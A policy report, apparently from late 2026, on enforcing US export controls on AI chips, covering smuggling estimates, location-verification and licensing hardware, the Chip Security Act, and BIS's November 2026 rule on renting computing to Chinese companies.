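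If the aim of withholding chips is to keep a lead in computing power, the growth of smuggling matters as much as its quantity. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so a constant amount of smuggling would soon become unimportant. But the central estimate for smuggled chips in 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, three times the figure for 2024. The temporary ban on the H20 accounts for part of the increase, and the ranges are wide enough that the true growth could have been much slower or faster.

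If the aim is an absolute level, the estimates are worrying because the smuggled total is nearly 14 times the 48,000 H100s that Heim and Egan's 60-day training run would need. But the chips may be scattered among hundreds of buyers, so the total does not show that any Chinese developer could carry out such a run with smuggled ones. Sellers who spoke to the *New York Times* in 2024 described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one order of 2,000. The alleged Super Micro diversions, however, involved up to 80,000 chips. If two-thirds of those went to one company that could house and connect them, the controls would have failed to prevent a run the size of Heim and Egan's.

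The most useful missing fact is therefore who has the chips. We would learn more about frontier training from a list of the ten largest holders of smuggled hardware in China than from a better estimate of the total. American intelligence agencies may have something like this list. ChinaTalk hopes the government secretly keeps a credible estimate, and argues that officials need providers to identify their customers to know how companies get around the rules.

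The detection rate is easier to measure. BIS could choose exported chips at random, visit the addresses where they are supposed to be and count how many are missing. Given what allegedly happened in the Super Micro inspections, the inspectors would have to switch the servers on and test them, or use some technical check of each chip's location. If 5% of a random sample had disappeared, officials could estimate total losses without knowing anything about smugglers, although some missing chips would have gone to countries other than China. CNAS considers detailed data on smuggling difficult to collect under existing law.

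In the meantime, customs records could help inspectors decide where to look first. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a tool that uses these records to estimate each country's share of chip imports. A country that imports far more chips than its data centres can house or power would be an obvious place to start.

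## Disabling a chip after it has been sold

American officials cannot seize a smuggled chip from a data centre in China, but they could still exclude its new holder if the chip could not run without permission. No AI chip on sale is known to work this way. A seller can refuse to help a chip's owner, and Nvidia has begun checking where some of its newer chips are. A chip that stopped working unless its licence was renewed would need a new design.

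| Method | What the chip needs | Effect on a chip kept offline | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing software, support and repairs | Nothing new | Small | Available now |
| Location check | A secret key and a network connection | None, but its silence may arouse suspicion | In use on some newer chips |
| Expiring licence | Circuits that count use and can block the chip | Stops when the licence runs out | Designs without a working prototype |
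| Remote shutdown | Circuits or firmware that obey an outside command | None | Nvidia denies that its chips can do it |

### What a seller can withhold now

An AI chip needs software from its maker, including the driver, which lets the host computer control the chip, and the firmware, which runs on the chip itself. The maker can refuse updates, technical support and paid software to a customer it distrusts. But drivers are nonrival, so a company that Nvidia refuses to serve can use a copy from someone else. Refusing paid software works better if the software must regularly contact the seller's server, though a developer can often use free software instead.

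A seller can withhold replacement chips more effectively because they are rival, but owners rarely need them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a company with 2,000 smuggled chips and no replacements would lose 36 in four years and keep more than 98% of its computing power.

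Sellers have more influence over companies that want to buy again. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Like the threat of an export ban, this requirement can influence a growing provider but not a disposable shell company.

### Checking where a chip is

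A location check relies on a secret key stored in the chip. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts timing. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time taken limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the greatest possible distance to the chip is:

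200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Suppose the server is in Singapore and a chip answers it in 10 milliseconds. The chip cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away, because an answer from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds. Officials who wanted a safety margin could assume the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The chip could then be up to 1,500 km away, which still excludes Hainan.

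The same answer would be much less useful if the server were in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. The chip would have to answer within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was not in China. A government checking chips in northern Vietnam would therefore need servers very close to the data centres.

Busy equipment or an indirect route can delay the answer and make a chip look farther away than it is, so a lawful chip may fail the check. Added delay cannot make a distant chip look nearer, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that other methods sometimes can. The physical limit still holds as long as the calculation assumes the fastest possible connection, the server is trustworthy and the right chip is answering.

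Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method that estimates the chip's most likely position from past measurements from each server. This estimate is more precise than the maximum distance, but only the maximum distance is guaranteed.

Satellite positioning would be more precise than timing checks, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which made the case for timing checks in 2024, describes it as easier to falsify. CSET puts the accuracy of timing checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so it can't detect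 a Chinese company renting it remotely.

CSET compared timing checks with the alternatives, requiring a good method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timing checks and physical inspections met all four requirements, CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains in an interview (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. Feldgoise still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results, and he thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

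Researchers have built a basic version of the timing check for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing suitable firmware would cost under $1 million and that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than the black-market price of five racks of Nvidia's B300 chips. Avellar and Grunewald think this method could be ready in about a year, whereas in 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years.

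The check depends on the secret key staying in the chip, and someone with physical access might extract it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of the GPUs in small-scale tests. A real system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, which is much harder.

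A chip also cannot respond to a location check while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so smugglers could divert it before its first check. Officials would know only that it had not come online. They would then have to contact the buyer to find out whether someone had stolen the chip or the buyer was still waiting for electricity. A location check does not disable a chip, so it helps only if officials or the seller can put pressure on someone once they know the chip is missing.

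### Licences that run out

A chip with an expiring licence would stop working unless the issuer renewed it. The issuer could exclude a user by letting the licence expire, without knowing where the chip was.

Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that puts thousands of small security blocks in a chip, each controlling circuits that the chip needs to work. Every block keeps a usage allowance, which falls as the chip calculates. To renew it, the chip produces a random number, and the issuer signs a licence containing that number. The blocks check the signature against a key permanently stored in the chip, then increase their allowance. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. If no licence arrives, the allowance runs out and the blocks disable their circuits.

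Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would add fewer than 400 million transistors, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, so they would take up little space.

Suppose each licence allows 10²¹ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers would use that up in about 29 days. In Heim and Egan's 60-day training run, each chip performs about 2 × 10²¹ operations, so the developer would need new licences about halfway through, and officials could refuse them if they had become worried.

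A licence is a short piece of data, so someone could carry it on a disk to an isolated data centre. This makes licensing more suitable than remote shutdown for chips that owners keep offline for security.

Ansari compares this design with two others. One routes all the AI chip's instructions and data through a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. One enclosure would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but a single failure would defeat the whole system, and nobody has published how much the design would slow the chip down. The other adds limits to the performance counters already in the H100. It would be the cheapest of the three, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined opponent because Nvidia built the counters to help engineers find faults.

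None of these designs has a working prototype, according to the research that Ansari reviews. That research estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the chips, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of them were in use. If serious work began at the end of 2026, licensing would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to withstand every attack, as long as attacks leave signs that inspectors can find. This standard is reasonable for a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but it helps little with chips smuggled into China, where American officials cannot examine them. Chips meant to enforce export controls would need to resist tampering by their holders for years without inspection.

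### Remote shutdown

A chip with remote shutdown would stop working after it received a signed command and verified the signature. The command could come from the manufacturer, a government or several bodies acting together. The chip would need a network connection and a part that its holder could not remove or bypass.

A company with smuggled chips could keep them offline. This would be inconvenient for a public chatbot but much less so for a training run, because chips in training mainly need to communicate with one another. Remote shutdown would therefore work best against customers who stay connected, most of whom bought their chips lawfully.

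Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a related method called geofencing, which restricts what a chip can do according to where it is. A geofenced AI chip might work only after confirming that it is in a permitted country. Disconnecting it would stop it from working, much as an expired licence would. But a lawful owner's chips could also stop working if a network fault kept them from confirming their location.

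### Nvidia's quarrel with China, and its own tracking software

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20. The regulator's statement, quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. The regulator had some reason to ask about tracking, because members of Congress had proposed compulsory location checks in May.

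Nvidia denied the accusation. In a blog post the following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways into a system). He distinguished these from optional software that the customer controls.

The accusation is more plausible for tracking than for shutdown. Researchers have shown that a basic location check can work on the H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H20. Their software prototype could not shut a chip down, and it does not show that Nvidia had installed similar software.

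In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia was developing a check based on how long its own servers took to communicate with each chip. Voltgrid News says the tool relies on signed reports from the chips, and that Nvidia supports these only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, both of which are newer than the H20.

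On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, for "non-US Neocloud providers", foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool lets these providers prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to a provider that refused.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If each counts as two H100s, that is about 1% of the world's computing power, judging by Epoch AI's estimates. Extending the tool could also make it harder for Nvidia to claim it did not know that chips were being diverted. Avellar and Grunewald explain that American sellers are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the buyer intended to divert the chips, but they must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning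 about them. If Nvidia receives a report that a chip is in the wrong country, that is a clear warning sign.

This is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches, since software that reports a chip's location need not be able to disable it. But Reber's distinction between hidden controls and optional software matters less to a provider that must install the software, and it is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials who distrusted the H20. The dispute has also become less commercially important. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter.

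### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved its own version in March 2026. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the Act had not become law by 5 December.

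The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers hardware, firmware, software and physical measures such as periodic audits. The department would choose among these, so the Act might not change the chips themselves. Rehman also points out that periodic inspections could be predictable, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. If the Act passed in December 2026 with this one-year deadline, the requirement would have to begin by December 2027.

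Faisal describes the current version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Feldgoise's team found that inventory tools were not secure enough, so if the department accepted them, companies could comply with the law using a method that CSET thinks a smuggler could defeat.

The Act would not require a kill switch or geofencing, according to a clause cited by the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act. The Center also says that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

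The chip industry has been inconsistent about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later decision to require its own tool supports Foster's account, at least for the newest chips.

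### Can a disabling function be made safe?

Nvidia has good reason to fear that hackers or hostile states could take over a disabling function. One stolen key might let an attacker stop chips in hospitals, banks and power companies in many countries at once. Lawful owners would suffer most, because they are more likely than smugglers to keep their chips connected.

The rightful holder of the key could also misuse it. If the Brazilian ministry in the earlier example bought chips that needed American licences, it would depend on Washington almost as much as if it had rented them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology if security mechanisms were compulsory, and China's questions about the H20 suggest that suspicion alone can do damage.

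One reply is to keep the function narrow. Critics have compared compulsory tracking to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that would have let American police read private messages. The Center for AI Safety answers that a location check does not reveal what a customer is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests revealing even less, by having the chip work out its own position and report only that it is in a permitted area. These are good answers for location checks, but a disabling function is harder to narrow because it has to be able to stop useful work. Engineers might design it to limit only the connections between chips, which would obstruct large training runs but leave a hospital's single server running.

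Another suggestion is to share authority, for example by requiring signatures from the manufacturer, the American government and the host country. This would make remote shutdown safer, since a thief would have to steal three keys and no government could act alone. But it would make an expiring licence riskier for owners, because any one of the three could stop the chips by refusing to sign. Letting any one signature renew the licence would be safer for owners, but then officials could exclude a user only if all three refused.

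Supporters also propose open designs, which outsiders could check for mistakes and hidden functions before the chips are made. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for security processors. Outsiders would still need to check that the finished chips matched the published design, and a suspicious government would probably want to take samples apart itself.

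These replies are stronger for location checks than for functions that can disable a chip, because an error in a location check usually leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a mistaken shutdown could close a data centre.

### Chips already in use

A new law or design does little about the hundreds of thousands of advanced chips that smugglers have probably taken to China. Fleet Intelligence's signed reports do not work on H100s or H200s. New firmware might add a location check, but the holder would have to install it, and a company with smuggled chips has no reason to do so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100's protection against installing older firmware is probably too weak, so reliable checks may need new chips. Security blocks or a sealed processor would have to be built into the hardware from the start.

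Officials can still check older chips whose owners are known and want to stay on good terms with the United States. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing serial numbers at random and asking each owner to send the chip to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. The two rate this method highly effective, whereas Feldgoise's team found that inspections by mail were not secure enough. Embassy staff would at least need to recognise replicas and altered serial numbers.

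Chips already sold will matter less over time if the market keeps growing. In four years, at the growth rate Epoch AI gives of about 2.5 times a year, they would account for less than 3% of all the computing power ever sold. But manufacturers will keep selling chips without built-in licensing until a new design is ready, which would be mid-2028 at the earliest according to estimates Ansari cites. At the same growth rate, the chips they sell without it between now and then would have about three times the computing power of all those sold so far.

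## When the law treats renting a chip as obtaining it

A location check can confirm that a chip is still in a Malaysian data centre, but the company using it may be in Shanghai. Until November 2026, such a rental generally broke no American rule for either the company or the provider. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

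The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) long treated renting chips as outside its export rules, then began to attach conditions about remote users to some chip shipments. BIS now requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that rents a large amount of computing to Chinese companies.

### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how its rules apply. BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries where shipping the same hardware would have required a licence.

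BIS took a similar view of software. A company could put a program on an American server and let foreigners use it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. In both cases the controlled item stayed where it was, and the customer only sent data and received results.

This distinction works well if officials are worried about someone keeping a machine, reselling it or taking it apart, but not if they are worried about access to computing power, because a renter gets as much work out of a chip-hour as an owner does.

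### From destination to headquarters

The October 2022 controls depended mainly on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could have chips delivered to a subsidiary in another country. BIS revised the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 2023, exporters of advanced chips also needed a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This report calls such a recipient a barred company.

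The change stopped a Shanghai company's Singapore subsidiary from buying advanced chips without a licence. The subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a Singaporean provider, because the recipient was then the provider, which was not Chinese.

Although renting was still not an export, BIS began asking about such customers in October 2024, when it offered data centres preapproval that would let them receive advanced chips more quickly. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that, to qualify, an operator might have to give detailed information about its customers, and its government had to assure the United States that the technology would be secure.

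In its last days the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. It would have restricted rentals indirectly, by letting the US government decide how many chips most countries received. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months.

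### Conditions on remote users

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed to consider exports of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also sets conditions on who may use the chips remotely. The company receiving them must check its customers' identities and keep out military users, weapons programmes and organisations on US blacklists. The exporter must give BIS a list of any intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are.

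Further conditions apply if the recipient rents the chips out. It must not transfer weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. It also must not let a prohibited military user run an algorithm trained on the chips, even remotely. These promises go well beyond the view BIS took in 2009, since they cover what a customer makes with a chip as well as the chip itself. But they bind only companies that want chips under this policy.

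After the January rule, BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications to send chips to barred companies outside China. A Shanghai company therefore has a better chance of getting an H200 delivered to Shanghai than to its own data centre in Malaysia, even though American officials could inspect it more easily in Malaysia.

### The confusion of spring 2026

By then exporters were unsure whether the headquarters requirement still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations and BIS had said it would not enforce that rule. An exporter could read BIS's statement as permission to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

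The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added to the uncertainty on 12 May 2026. It decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, so it could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, think the decision had little practical effect, because the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

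BIS answered the exporters' question on Sunday 31 May. It confirmed that the headquarters requirement still applied, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. It also said that, until further notice, "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using and servicing chips they already had. The guidance did not define a bona fide operator, an omission that later mattered to providers with Chinese customers.

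None of this covered ordinary renting. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still working out how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

### A shipping rule that reaches rentals

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is an interim final rule, which means BIS may still revise it after reading public comments, due by 19 January 2027. BIS issued the rule but said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

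The BIS rule treats large-scale renting to barred companies as an end use of the hardware. Export law already allowed BIS to require a licence because of what a recipient would do with an item, such as building missiles, and BIS has now applied the same approach to the customers a data centre serves. BIS did not declare that renting is an export, and Wiley Rein finds that the rule narrows the old position considerably without completely overturning it.

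A supplier must get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing to barred companies. The rule covers exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. It also covers related software and technology.

Often there will be no such customer when the chips arrive. If the operator later starts renting to barred companies above the limit, the rule counts the new use as a transfer, even though the chips have not moved. The owner or operator then needs the licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale, such as one that bought the chips second-hand.

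Putting the chips in a foreign-made server does not avoid the restrictions either. The export regulations usually exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but BIS has ruled out that exemption when someone knows of the prohibited use.

BIS will review licence applications for these data centres case by case. The table shows how the rules would treat a Shanghai company with no military connections in December 2026.

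| What the company wants | Who needs a licence | BIS's starting point |
|---|---|---|
| H200s delivered to Shanghai | The exporter | Case by case, with conditions |
| H200s delivered to its own data centre in Malaysia | The exporter | Refusal |
| Computing above the limit, rented from a foreign provider | The chip supplier or the provider | Case by case |
| Computing below the limit, rented from a foreign provider | Nobody, for the rental itself | None |
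| Computing rented inside the United States | Generally nobody | None |

Under the rules as written, a Chinese company that wants chips outside China is still better off renting them than buying them. The difference may be small in practice, because BIS can refuse as many case-by-case applications as it likes.

### How many chips count as significant

The limit is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. To convert this into chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip. An H100 has the same arithmetic speed as an H200, so its score is also 15,832:

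12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Nvidia's newer B200 does about 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, for a score of 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 576 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

Datasheets often list speeds twice as high, which a chip reaches only when half the numbers in certain calculations are zero. The regulations use the ordinary speed, so someone who used the higher figure would wrongly put the limit at 379 H100s.

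The limit of 757 H100s is far below the scale of frontier training. Heim and Egan wanted providers to start checking customers at 10²⁶ operations, which 48,000 H100s would take 60 days to perform. In the same time, 757 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2% of that threshold. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, would be at roughly seven times the limit if those chips were B200s.

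BIS may have set such a low limit partly because it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. The limit will not do much to restrict smaller services. In the earlier example, one H200 could serve 64 people at a time with a 70-gigabyte model, so 757 H200s could serve about 48,000.

Unlike a limit on total operations, a limit on TPP restricts how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not for how long. A company could keep 700 H100s busy for years without reaching the limit.

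### What goes into the total

An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting one large cluster between two buildings, because the limit applies to "linked" data centres as well as single ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Data centres without such links count separately. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, 7,000 in total, without exceeding the limit at any site. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips would have to exchange results over slow connections. It could much more easily use them to answer customers' questions, or to generate the many attempts at a task that reinforcement learning requires. If the company used its own software to make the ten sites work together, lawyers could argue about whether the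 sites had become linked, and the operators might not know the company was combining them.

The limit's effect also depends on whether operators must add up computing power across customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same building, together they exceed the limit, but each is well below it. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing supplied to "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster's summary refers to companies in the plural. The law firm recommends that the industry comment on how BIS adds up computing power, and that operators with several sites consider keeping capacity for barred companies separate from other customers' capacity.

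BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people online, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could cover a lot of computing, since large shopping and social media companies make recommendations to hundreds of millions of people.

It is also the hardest part of the rule to check. The same chip can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night. Heim and Egan pointed out that a provider can measure a customer's use from billing records, but those records would look much the same for both jobs. To rely on the exemption safely, an operator would need some evidence of what its customer was running.

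### Who must know what

The licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows when it makes the transfer. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a person deliberately avoids the facts. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

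Suppose a server builder in Taiwan sells 2,000 B200s to a data centre in India. If the data centre has announced that a Shanghai company will rent half of them, the builder knows enough to need a licence. If the Shanghai company instead signs its contract six months after delivery, the builder has done nothing wrong, and the data centre must apply for the licence. But once the builder hears about the contract, it cannot send more chips for the same use without a licence.

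The case becomes harder if the Shanghai company rents through a reseller in Dubai. The rule covers indirect access, so it could still apply despite the reseller's address. The data centre would have to find out who the reseller's customers were, and the server builder would have to rely on what the data centre told it. A supplier several steps away from the user could honestly know nothing about the user, and then the requirement would not apply to that supplier.

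This weakness may help to explain the separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule says have a higher than usual risk of diversion. The requirement applies whatever the supplier knows, so BIS can examine each proposed shipment, ask who will use the chips and refuse a licence before they leave. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the list after consulting other officials.

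Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from that requirement if the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The rule on renting still applies to them. An American company could bring 2,000 B200s into Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) collects reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. All this happened within about two weeks of the rule taking effect, which suggests that control over future shipments gives Washington considerable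 influence over foreign providers, at least while they are still expanding.

### Rentals that began before the rule

Some data centres were already renting above the limit when BIS published the rule. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".

An operator with a full building and a Chinese tenant committed for five to seven years might prefer to keep the tenant and accept the restrictions. BIS would then have to decide whether to go further, for instance by putting the operator on the Entity List, which would also make replacement parts harder to get.

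The rule also contains statements about whether earlier deployments were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". If the deployments were illegal, an operator may have been breaking the law for years, which is a far worse position than only having to apply for a licence.

Operators have a good argument that they did nothing wrong. BIS had said twice that supplying computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and in May 2026 it told bona fide operators that they could keep using their chips. If renting to Chinese companies had already required a licence, a new rule would have been largely unnecessary.

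BIS could reply that some of these arrangements were rentals only in name. If a provider bought chips to a Chinese company's specifications, reserved all of them for that company and let it run the site, BIS might say the chips were destined for the Chinese company from the start. The headquarters requirement would then have applied since 2023. The May guidance would not protect such a provider either, because it covered only operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the export regulations.

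The argument is much stronger when a single Chinese customer has reserved a building than when a provider sells chip-hours to hundreds of companies. Operators have little guidance on the cases in between, because BIS has never said how much control a customer can have before it counts as the recipient of the chips.

### Other countries' rules

Governments outside the United States have mostly regulated the movement of chips rather than their rental. In July 2025, for example, Malaysia announced that it would require a permit for exporting or transhipping advanced American AI chips. This helps stop chips from leaving Malaysia for China, but it does not stop a Malaysian provider from renting them to a Chinese company.

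A Malaysian provider may comply with Malaysian law and still lose its chip supply for breaking an American rule. BIS has warned that it may act against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to adopt similar rules.

### What Congress could add

The November rule depends on shipments, so it does not cover chips that never leave the United States. The export regulations cover a transfer within a country only if that country is foreign. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A company that moved its rentals from Malaysia to Virginia would therefore escape the rule.

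The Remote Access Security Act, a bill sponsored by Mike Lawler, would extend BIS's authority over exports, reexports and transfers to cover remote access by foreign persons. BIS could then require a licence for that access, wherever the chip was and whenever it had been shipped. The bill would not require BIS to use this power, so the effect on customers would depend on the regulations that followed.

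The House of Representatives has passed the bill (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*), but it had not become law by 5 December 2026. Patel and colleagues expected it or something similar to move forward after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, but worried that politicians had not thought through the consequences. Huang has since returned to the job.

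The Cloud Security Act has a narrower purpose. According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026), it would require American cloud companies to check whether certain foreign organisations are using US data centres to train AI models. It had not become law either.

The two bills would work best together. Lawler's would let BIS forbid a Chinese company to use chips in Virginia, but the ban would achieve little if the company could rent them through an American shell company without anyone having to ask who owned the shell. The Cloud Security Act would require providers to ask, but on its own it would leave them free to accept many of the customers they identified.

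## Whether providers can identify renters and cut them off

A licence requirement for renting chips to Chinese companies, such as the one BIS introduced in November 2026, depends on providers knowing which customers are Chinese and being able to cut them off. A provider can cut off an account within minutes, but finding out who is behind it is harder, because the name on the account may belong to a subsidiary, a reseller or the victim of a theft.

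### What a provider sees

A new customer gives the provider a name, an address and a means of payment. A customer that wants thousands of chips usually must also negotiate a contract, so the provider's staff deal with its managers and lawyers before any work begins. The provider then collects records as it runs the service.

| Record | What it can reveal | How a customer can obscure it |
|---|---|---|
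| Account and payment | Name, bank and country | Renting through a subsidiary or reseller |
| Chip-hours | The most computing the customer can have done | Spreading work over several accounts or providers |
| Login addresses | Where the customer's staff connect from | Connecting through a computer in another country |
| Network traffic | How much data moves, when and where to | Encryption, though it hides only the content |
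| Electricity use | How hard the chips are working | Running pointless calculations |

The provider often can't see what a job contains, because the customer runs its own software and can encrypt stored files with a key that the provider does not hold. Chips normally process data unencrypted, so the provider could try to read it from memory. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips offer a mode called confidential computing, which is designed to prevent this. It hides what the customer is calculating, but the provider can still count the chip-hours and measure the electricity used.

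Those measurements give some idea of what a customer is running. In a large training run, the power use of thousands of chips tends to rise and fall together, and little data leaves the building. A chatbot service exchanges many small messages with its users and gets busier when they are awake. A provider could often distinguish the two without reading the customer's data. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because much of it resembles a chatbot service. These patterns don't show who the customer is.

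### How a provider ends access

Blocking a customer's passwords may not stop its work, because a program that is already running doesn't need anyone to log in again. The provider must also shut down the machines or disconnect them from the network. If the customer has whole servers to itself, the provider can switch them off remotely through a small management computer built into each one. The provider can rent the chips to someone else once it has cleared them.

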